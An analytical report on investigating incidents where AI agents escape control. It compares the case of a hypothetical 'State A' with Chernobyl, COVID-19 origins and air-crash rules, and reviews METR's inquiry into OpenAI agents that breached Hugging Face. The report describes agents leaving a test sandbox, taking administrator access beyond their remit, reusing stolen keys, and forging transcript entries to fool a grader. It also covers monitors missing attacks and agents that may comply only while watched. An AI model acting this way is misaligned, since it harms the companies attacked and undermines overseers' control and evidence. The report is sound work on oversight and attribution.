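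Foreign instruments could show that a reactor had failed and roughly where, but the rest of the world depended on the Soviet government to learn why. On 9 May Soviet officials told the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, that they were willing to provide information, and the agency called a meeting of experts in Vienna for late August. The Soviet delegation brought a report of about 400 pages, according to a review of it in the journal *Environment*, *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences*. This was remarkably open for the Soviet Union, but the delegation's paper, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), was based on the conclusions of the Soviet government's own commission.

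The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, then had only weeks to write the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). It wrote the report jointly with the Soviet experts who had presented the accident, and the agency calls it an "agreed report". INSAG put most of the blame on the operators. They had been testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed to a stop, and for the test they had switched off safety systems and pulled nearly all the control rods out of the core. In INSAG's view, the reactor's design had made these errors worse.

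INSAG gave the reactor's design much more weight in its revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). In this type of reactor, the nuclear reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam, whereas in most reactors a loss of water slows it down. The control rods also had graphite sections that displaced water as they entered, and for a few seconds this could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Soviet engineers had measured this effect at another plant in 1983. The operators may have set off the final surge when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods. INSAG also dropped some of its charges against the operators. For example, it had accused them of breaking a rule against running at low power, but no such rule had existed.

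INSAG changed its emphasis but, according to the IAEA, still stood by its general conclusions of 1986. The change mattered because the Soviet Union was still running other reactors of the same type, and better training would deal with careless operators but not with the control rods. INSAG revised its view largely because a Soviet commission had re-examined the accident in 1991 and changed the state's account of it. INSAG printed the commission's report as an annex.

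The Soviet delegation could mislead the meeting in Vienna by describing the operators' actions accurately and saying less about the control rods. State A's engineers could do the same by handing over a complete log of the incident without mentioning that the shutdown command had failed in a test the year before.

A Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, to ten years in prison, of which he served three. He later argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report got the physics wrong. He rejected its assumption that the water had begun to boil at the bottom of the core and made the flow unstable, and said he had told the IAEA so in 1987. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the designers also had an interest in blaming him, and they had far more influence over what the Soviet Union told the meeting.

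### COVID-19 and the missing records

On 31 December 2019, WHO's China office learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China and WHO agreed terms for a study of the virus's origin only in July 2020, and the foreign experts did not arrive until January 2021. Under those terms, Chinese scientists carried out the initial studies, and the foreign experts reviewed the results with them. The joint team ranked four explanations. It considered it "likely to very likely" that the virus had passed from bats to people through another animal, and "possible to likely" that it had jumped directly. Fortune (2021) reported that the team thought it "possible" that frozen food had brought the virus into China, and "extremely unlikely" that it came from a laboratory.

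WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not endorse this ranking. He said, "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough", and called for more timely and complete sharing of data. The United States, Japan, Britain and other governments criticised the study on the same day. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to discuss the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. Because the two sides negotiated the ranking, it is a poor guide to what either believed.

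In November 2021, WHO set up a new panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). The group reported in June 2025 that most of the available scientific evidence supports an animal origin, but it could not determine when, where or how the virus first infected a person.

The case for an animal origin centres on Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. About a third of the early patients whose history was known had a link to the market, and even those without one tended to live nearby. After the authorities closed it on 1 January 2020, investigators found the virus in 73 of 923 samples from its surfaces and drains. Some of the positive samples also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus. However, samples from 457 animals in and around the market all tested negative. Doctors had also used a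 link to the market as one way to identify early cases, so they may have missed patients elsewhere. The virus may have first reached people at the market, or an infected visitor may have spread it there.

The case for a laboratory origin begins with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the first known cases appeared. Since about 2013 it had held a sample containing a virus that shares 96.1% of the pandemic virus's genome. The closest known relative, from Laos, shares 96.8%, which still leaves almost a thousand differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters, far too many for either virus to be the direct source. Some scientists also point to the furin cleavage site, a short section of the genome that helps the virus to enter cells and that no known close relative has. SAGO replied that more distant coronaviruses have evolved similar sites in nature.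 In 2023 the FBI and the US Department of Energy thought a laboratory incident most likely, while five other parts of the US intelligence community favoured natural exposure. They agreed that there was no direct evidence that the virus had been in a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic.

WHO lists the information that its panel, SAGO, requested but did not receive. China refused requests for further investigations and audits at the Wuhan laboratories and for interviews with their staff, and did not supply the staff's health records. Laboratory representatives told the 2021 team that they had followed safety procedures, but the team did not physically inspect the laboratories. A Chinese database held 508 unreleased virus sequences from patients who fell ill in early 2020. SAGO had no records of which farms supplied the market or how many animals of each species the market had sold. The United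 States did not share the data behind its intelligence reports, and Germany said its report was not finished.

The gaps in the evidence weaken both explanations. When the first SARS virus spread from animals to people again at the end of 2003, after the main epidemic, Chinese investigators found it in 14 of 18 animals at a market in Guangdong. In 2004 they tested animals at the farms that had supplied the market. Nobody has published a comparable search of the supply chain for COVID-19, so the animal hypothesis lacks the evidence that could confirm it. Concealment in the supply chain would not be evidence of a laboratory origin, because wildlife trading in such markets was illegal and dealers had their own reasons to say little. SAGO said it could neither rule out nor prove the laboratory hypothesis.

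This makes "best supported by the available evidence" a weaker statement than it sounds. Scientists could publish studies of bats, genomes and market drains, but they had never seen the laboratory records of staff sick leave or freezer inventories. Clean records would make an animal origin look much more likely than it does now, while records showing three infected researchers in November 2019 would make it look much less likely. Even if China released clean records now, many people would suspect that they had been written after the fact.

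In a white paper published in April 2025, China's government said that its part of the work was finished and again blamed imported frozen goods. It wants investigators to look at laboratories in other countries. SAGO's members were also divided. Three, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be named as authors, a fourth resigned two weeks before SAGO's report was published, and a fifth put on record that she disagreed with assessing a laboratory origin at all.

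Critics told Inter Press Service (2025) that the report added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found. They are largely right that it offered few new facts, but only the panel had the standing to put governments' refusals on record for WHO. A later *Nature* article by 23 of the panel's 27 original members, carried in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, repeats that there can be no certainty until more data appear.

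### Aviation, where foreigners have a seat by rule

WHO had to negotiate access to Wuhan after the outbreak, whereas international rules already set out who may take part in air crash investigations. Those rules are in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, which ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, publishes as *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024).

The country where the aircraft crashed runs the investigation. It must preserve the evidence and quickly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Each of those may send an accredited representative. Britain's AAIB, which investigates air accidents, says a representative may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and see all the relevant evidence. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and it may not apportion blame. This makes the system easier for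 governments to accept, because letting foreign investigators in after a crash is routine and isn't taken as an admission of fault.

The host still has a great deal of power. The NTSB, the American investigator, notes that the host controls the release of all information. If the host does not investigate, one of the other entitled countries may ask to take over, and may go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days. But ICAO says this does not necessarily give it access to the site, the wreckage or anything else in the host's territory. The arrangement can also leave a state investigating itself. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, it denied responsibility for three days and then led the investigation into its own missile operators. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, complained that Iran's final report did not explain why the airliner was shot down.

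Annex 13 would need changes to fit State A's case. It gives the strongest rights to countries connected with the aircraft. According to ICAO's summary, a country whose citizens died may send an expert to visit the scene, but the expert gets only the factual information that the host has approved for public release. The countries where the hospital, the port and the bank are located would be in that weaker position, while a country whose company had trained the model could participate fully in the investigation. It is also unclear which country would be the host, because the damage occurred in three countries and the machines are in a fourth. A treaty on AI incidents would have to give the countries that suffered the damage a right to the logs.

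Since 26 November 2026, the annex has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft, and investigators may now examine the pilot's ground station and its data link to the aircraft. Investigators of an AI incident would need similar access, because they could not tell from the model's weights alone who had been sending it instructions.

### A release first, a cause much later

| Case | Outsiders learn that something is wrong | Outsiders locate the source | Source of the explanation |
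|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, April 1979 | Early 1980, from press reports | 1994 | Former insiders, still unchecked |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | After two days | The same day, roughly | Soviet accounts of 1986 and 1991 |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | Not yet | None established |

State A's neighbours could show without A's help that harmful acts had occurred, just as Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl with its own instruments. They should expect some confusion at first, because the hospital's engineers would probably begin by looking for a fault in their own systems, as the staff at Forsmark did.

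Investigators would determine whether an AI system carried out the acts partly from traces left on the victims' systems. At Sverdlovsk, the decisive medical evidence was tissue that local pathologists had kept after the KGB took the files. The hospital, port and bank should therefore copy their affected disks and network traffic records before they repair anything. Those copies might contain the agents' commands and working notes. Even a perfect identification would leave many questions unanswered. Scientists had the full genome of the COVID-19 virus by 11 January 2020, and they still do not know how it reached its first human host.

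Evidence from outside the state is weakest on whether a human directed the acts. If somebody at Compound 19 had opened the vent on purpose, the same people would have fallen ill and Meselson's map would look the same. Investigators could likewise use the victims' logs to trace the acts to a data hall in State A without learning whether anybody there had given an order. To find that out, they would need access to State A's records or staff, and the records would have to be secured within hours, before anyone had reason to alter or delete them.

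Whether A can now stop its AI agents depends on why it could not stop them before. Measurements at foreign stations could show that fallout from Chernobyl declined after about ten days, but not whether the next emergency shutdown at a similar reactor would work. If A blames a careless operator when the fault is in the shutdown command, it will fix the wrong problem and sincerely report that it has regained control.

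Tracing the attack to State A may be harder than tracing the anthrax was at Sverdlovsk, because agents can choose their route, while spores are carried by the wind. The three affected countries could work backwards by comparing the times and origins of their traffic, as Meselson's team did from the locations of the villages. But the trail might end at a rented server in a fourth country, which might not be where the attack began, just as the Huanan market may not have been where the virus originated. If the trail does lead to A, its neighbours would know enough to decide whether to cut their links to it, but they would need to know more to decide when it was safe to restore them.

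## The outside investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Within weeks of agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of its records of the incident. No government ran the agents or was accused of losing control of them. The incident was still much closer to State A's case than anything investigated in Syria or Wuhan, and OpenAI answered the researchers' questions. But the agreed terms did not cover whether the operator can now control its agents, which is what State A's neighbours would most want to know.

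### The attack and the five elements

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, when some of the agents left the test environment, reached the open internet and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face contacted the FBI and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents, at least a week after they started to misbehave.

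Three of the five elements of a finding against State A were present. The acts were harmful and unauthorised, AI agents carried them out, and no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had only told them to hack the software in the exercise.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI could stop the agents, because for several days it did not know that they were inside another company's systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to the outside researchers' report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI has said that agents were still compromising parts of its own infrastructure between then and 19 July. OpenAI does not seem to have been constraining its agents reliably, so the UN panel's definition of loss of control arguably fits that week. The definition does not fit the weeks that followed,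 because the activity stopped and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of it.

The fifth element, a tie to a state, was weak. An American company ran the agents, but the US government had not deployed them, and no state had lost control of an AI system.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and whether they could cause a catastrophe. It sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed terms with OpenAI for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about the data and then to fill gaps in it, for a total of six days on site. The report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended, whereas the OPCW's attribution team published its findings on Ltamenah three years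 after the event.

The investigators asked which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The question is reasonable, although the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's model to the design of the test.

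OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from 7 July or later. The company said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day. METR had no remit to check this claim.

The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and from over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged these messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and often got it, but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

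METR secured the right to publicly describe the scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, and it removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR's private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 word for word. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

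### What the terms left out

The investigation did not cover:

- similar misbehaviour by agents in training since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July;
- the full extent of the security breach, including whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else;
- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances;
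- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether those it had switched off for the test would have prevented the attack;
- OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the accuracy of its published report.

Some of these limits are reasonable. Three people could not audit a company's training methods in two days, and METR said it saw great value in bringing in outsiders early, while OpenAI was still investigating. Together, however, the exclusions confine the report to the first three elements. It can help a reader decide what the agents did and whether anybody told them to, but it offers little help with the fourth element, because judging present control requires knowing the safeguards, the cause of the behaviour and the planned remedies.

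The end date matters for the same reason. It suits an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July. But the following days, when agents were still at large in OpenAI's infrastructure, would probably have shown more about how far the company could control them. If State A chose the dates of an inquiry, it could exclude its failed shutdown attempts without withholding any records from the agreed period.

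The terms also kept the investigators from examining whether OpenAI's training had led agents to comply with other agents. Agents received requests and assignments from other agents and may have taken these for orders. An OpenAI researcher remarked that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. In State A's case, examining the role of training could show whether the agents ignored their training or followed it in a situation it was not intended for.

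### Records that the operator supplied

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in a draft that the data was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI used a simpler selection rule this time, including any agent whose transcript mentioned the main message board. This method was better even apart from the larger number of transcripts, because it left OpenAI less room to decide what was relevant.

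To find out how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. For a share of 90% and a random sample of 100, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be a few points higher or lower. Investigators in State A could use the same test on any two sets of records that ought to match. Its weakness is that OpenAI supplied both sets. A message missing from the board's records could never enter the sample. Agents did communicate in other places too, and METR thought that these held only a small minority of the relevant messages.

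Agents could have altered the message records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any way that mattered, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from those last days. Agents had falsified small parts of over 7% of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out larger changes that left no trace.

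METR relied partly on OpenAI's attestation that it had not redacted the transcripts to judge whether they were complete. The investigators saw no sign of redaction. Hugging Face's account provided one independent check, since the company said it shut the agents out on 13 July and the transcripts fit that date. A closer comparison would have needed exact times, but the transcripts included only approximate times for the start and end of each run. The investigators estimated when individual actions had happened, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could test their method. Investigators would need exact times for far more actions to match State A's records against the logs of the hospital and the port.

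### An AI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish them.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models, do most of the reading, and checked what they could by hand. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR admits that it often had to defer to the model's analysis and describes three dangers of doing so.

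First, the analysis agents made plain errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it failed to catch other mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an analysis agent described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When METR asked a second agent to review the case, that agent suggested the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the act, even though approval from accomplices does not excuse deception.

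Finally, the model might have lied. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. A model from another developer would have had less obvious reason to cover for the agents, though it could still have made the other mistakes. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested its monitoring software on incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

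METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI, and the arithmetic supports this. It also says it is less sure of its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand. The investigators published the examples of bad analysis alongside their findings, which gives readers some basis for judging how far to trust the rest.

### Whether the investigation was independent

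Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, objected that the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Common Dreams quotes them as arguing that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts. They want a federal body that could compel evidence and work with groups such as METR, so they object to the arrangement more than to the people involved.

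In its defence, METR says that it took no payment, that it stands by its conclusions, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where noted in the report. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR as funded by donations and unpaid for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI also did more than the agreement required by handing over more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and by twice extending the work after the investigators raised problems with the data.

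However, METR concedes much of the critics' point in a footnote. It says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that it worried its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It acknowledges that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but maintains that its substantive claims are sound. Readers can't tell which judgment calls were affected, so they can't correct for them.

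The worry was reasonable, because an investigator that depends on invitations has to consider whether it will be invited again, even if everyone involved is honest. OpenAI could have kept METR out without breaking any agreement, whereas North Korea breached its safeguards agreement when it refused the IAEA's special inspection.

The critics are therefore right about the terms, but that doesn't make the findings wrong. A company that controls access and redaction can easily keep facts out of a report, but it would find it much harder to make three named researchers publish something false. The report is also unflattering to OpenAI. Readers have good reason to trust what it states, but they should not be reassured when it doesn't mention a problem.

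Other bodies have had less evidence to work with. The UN's scientific panel on AI used the incident in its September brief but relied on published accounts and did not investigate the attack. Any gaps in those accounts therefore carry over into the brief, and a government that cited METR and the panel as two independent confirmations would be overstating its evidence. US Senator Josh Hawley announced plans for a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

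### The access METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a post on how to investigate an AI system's propensities (what it tends to do and why) after a serious incident. METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was clearly the narrower kind.

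| What METR's post asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
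| Ablation tests, for the most thorough inquiries | Out of scope |

In an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a particular kind of training caused the problem, but a developer would have to agree to retrain at least part of the model.

Anthropic's inquiry into its own incidents shows how much an investigator loses by not being able to run the model. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Its researchers then reran the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic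 now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

A second model in the same inquiry had stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When the researchers ran it again, it continued attacking in most cases. Anthropic therefore thinks the first outcome may have been luck, though anyone who read only that transcript would have credited the model with restraint.

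Copies of State A's agents could be useful in the same way. Investigators can give a fresh copy the record up to a chosen moment and observe what it does next, as often as they like. They would have to treat the results with some care. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of one incident, and the models took harmful actions less often, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because the models were right, Anthropic was cautious about predicting their behavior in the real world.

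### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its own incidents, on broader terms than OpenAI's. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

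While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. That search, which Anthropic had left largely to an AI agent, had found three incidents. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Having to prepare records for an outsider can evidently teach an operator something even before the outsider reads them.

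Anthropic has also given METR more freedom to publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish assessments of risks and incidents without prior approval, but Anthropic can still redact customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how it builds its models.

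Two METR reports published after the announcement had begun under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The second report, published on 5 November, covered the use of AI in Anthropic's research. Scripps News notes that Anthropic's redactions to this report limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

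That November report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet, so outsiders cannot tell how well the wider terms work when the company that granted them dislikes the findings.

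## The access and expertise an AI investigation would need

METR could describe what OpenAI's agents did because the company gave it the agents' records. An international team could not count on State A to do the same, so it should know in advance what it can establish without A's help.

| Element | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it | Available without State A's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
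| Harmful or unauthorised acts occurred | System logs and disk copies from the hospital, port and bank | The victims | Yes |
| An AI system carried them out | Commands and working notes on machines outside A; the operator's activity logs; a copy of the model to rerun | Victims and cloud companies; the operator | Partly: outside traces may reveal an agent at work, but not always which model |
| No human directed them | Prompts, login records, training records, interviews with staff and officials | The operator, the ministry, the intelligence service | Hardly ever |
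| Those responsible cannot now direct, constrain or stop the system | Supervised attempts to halt and redirect it; a search for other copies; the cause of the behaviour | The operator; cloud companies that may host copies | No, apart from signs that the agents are still active |
| The system is tied to State A | Network routes, hosting and payment records, chip sales, power use; ownership and deployment papers | Network and cloud companies, chip suppliers, satellite operators; A's government | Often for the location, rarely for the government's role |

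### What the records can show

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a cloud server that an unrelated customer had rented. In a passage in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face explains that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this server while fighting off the intrusion and later used them to reconstruct the attack. It had these logs about a week before anyone knew whose agents had left them. State A's neighbours could likewise retrieve logs from a rented server in a fourth country, if the server's owner or a local court let them.

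Records are much more convincing when two organisations collected them separately and they match. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes comparing findings with Hugging Face on 20 July. The stolen credentials OpenAI had found were the same ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Both investigations had also turned up the name of the same OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. If State A refuses to cooperate, investigators will have only one of the two sets of records needed for such a comparison.

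Chip and power data can help establish the tie to State A. Sales records may show that A bought enough chips for a large data centre, and satellite images may show where it put them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests further research on estimating a data centre's energy use from thermal images. Such estimates would be most useful for checking a specific claim. If A announces that it has shut down a hall that normally draws 40 megawatts, and the building stays as warm as before, something in it is still running. The images could not show what was running, because chips draw much the same power whether they are running rogue agents or a weather forecast.

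The operator's records contain the most detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers log all inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, including its instructions, the web pages it reads, its written reasoning and its actions. It also says investigators should see change logs, which record what the developer altered in each version. In serious cases, investigators might need to run the same version of the model in the same software environment.

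These records help answer different questions. The instructions show what people asked for, and the change logs may show that the problem began after an update. Training records might reveal a hidden trigger, or rewards that encouraged the behaviour. A copy of the weights lets investigators replay the incident. The written reasoning may suggest that nobody gave an order, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

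Much of this evidence may be gone before investigators arrive, even if no one has acted in bad faith. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to approved customers under which they stored no data unless the law required it. If a ministry in State A runs its agents under such an agreement, the developer may have nothing to hand over.

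### Full cooperation and refusal

If State A opened its data centres, records and staff to the investigators, they could probably confirm the acts, which AI system carried them out, and that system's link to the state. They would match the hospital's logs against the operator's, rerun the model from the same starting point, and read the contract under which the ministry deployed it.

Investigators could also check the known channels through which a human could have given the order, but finding nothing would not rule one out. A government whose intelligence service had sent the agents could appear to cooperate fully by opening the data centre to inspectors while keeping the service's files closed. To test the fourth element, investigators could watch the operator try to stop the agents. Repeated failure could confirm the rival's claim, but success would be harder to interpret.

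If A refuses, the three countries' own logs would still confirm the acts. Notes on a rented server could make it very likely that an AI agent carried them out, and network routes and payment records might lead to A's territory. But investigators could not confirm the two elements that distinguish a loss of control from a deliberate attack. Continued disruption would not help, because a covert attack would produce the same traffic.

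Attempts to regain control may leave some evidence abroad. If A's engineers send urgent requests to foreign cloud companies to shut down particular accounts, those companies will have the messages. If A cuts power to one of its own data centres during the attack, satellites may detect the building cooling. A government could stage both, but shutting down a data centre is expensive, which makes a staged shutdown less likely. Without such evidence, investigators could report only that AI agents, apparently running in A, had disrupted three countries and were still active on a certain date.

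### Watching the operator try to stop the system

The UN panel's definition asks whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, so inspectors would need to test all three. To test direction, the operator could order the agents to drop their task and do something harmless and easy to check. To test constraint, it could withdraw a permission, such as internet access, while inspectors watched whether the agents found another route. To test stopping, it could order the agents to halt. The inspectors should choose the moment and the agents so that the operator cannot rehearse. Engineers at the hospital and the port should watch their own traffic during each test, because the operator's screen might wrongly show that the agents had stopped.

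Testing live agents could also cause new damage, for example if the agents respond to a blocked route by breaking into another system. Starting with copies on a closed network would be safer. But the copies might behave differently, so investigators would still need to test the live agents once tests on the copies gave good results.

A failed halt has several possible explanations. The command may never have reached the machines, or it may have reached them and the agents restarted elsewhere. The operator may also have failed on purpose, because a state that launched the attack would want inspectors to believe it had lost control. Inspectors would therefore need their own record of the command being sent and received, and they should ask for a second attempt by a cruder method, such as cutting the power to a data hall while they watch. If the same agents then carried on from other machines,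 it would be hard to blame the failure on a mistyped command.

A successful halt proves less than it seems to. Suppose inspectors order 30 halts at random moments and all of them work. If each halt has a chance p of failing, the chance of 30 successes in a row is

(1 − p)^30,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.095. Thirty clean halts are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The calculation also assumes that the agents treat every halt alike. An agent that recognises a test may comply while inspectors are watching and behave differently later.

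Successful halts, however many, would cover only the copies that the operator knew about. OpenAI's report shows how easily a halt can mislead. On 5 July the company took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Its cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found a new way to pass one another messages. By 23 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible. They then discovered another saved version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. An inspector who had watched the earlier shutdown would have seen it succeed, but would have been wrong to certify that no version was still running.

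Agents can also leave behind keys and code that remain usable after the agents are stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code from the earlier intrusion in storage and used them to regain administrator access. State A could likewise halt every copy of one model and then lose control of another that found keys the first had left. Inspectors should therefore ask which credentials the operator has replaced as well as which agents it has stopped.

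An operator can be honest and still be wrong about all this. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

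Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI learned three days later what had happened. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents were under control, the company could have said yes in good faith.

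Inspectors should therefore also test what the operator notices. With the permission of one or two senior people, they could start an extra, harmless copy of the model somewhere in the data centre and time how long staff take to find it. If staff take six days, the operator's assurance that no other copies are running is very weak evidence. Inspectors should also ask whether the operator's planned countermeasures reliably address the root cause, a question METR recommends, according to The Decoder.

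According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is difficult to verify anything about every running copy of a model, and the most promising approach is to keep the weights at a few monitored sites, secured even against the developer's own staff. This would make a search for copies much shorter, but only if the operator had done it before the incident, and it would not help with weights that had already left.

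### When the system can alter the evidence

In an AI case, the system under investigation may itself be able to alter the evidence. Chemical, biological and nuclear investigations face this risk only from people, as when the KGB removed the hospital files at Sverdlovsk.

Some of OpenAI's agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, the transcript showed an agent running a command that should have printed a particular word, but recorded a different word as the output. According to METR, the agents wanted to fool an automated grader they expected to check how they had solved their tasks. METR found no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it meant to deceive humans. OpenAI was not running the check the agents expected, but the false entries still corrupted the evidence.

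METR thought it unlikely that agents had falsified records on a large scale without anyone noticing. It had found crude trials but no moderately ambitious attempts, and it reasoned that agents would have made some of those before they could produce a perfect forgery. The argument is sensible, but it depends on METR being able to spot such attempts. The AI tool that searched the transcripts missed tampering by the agent that had set up the main message board, so it could have missed other tampering.

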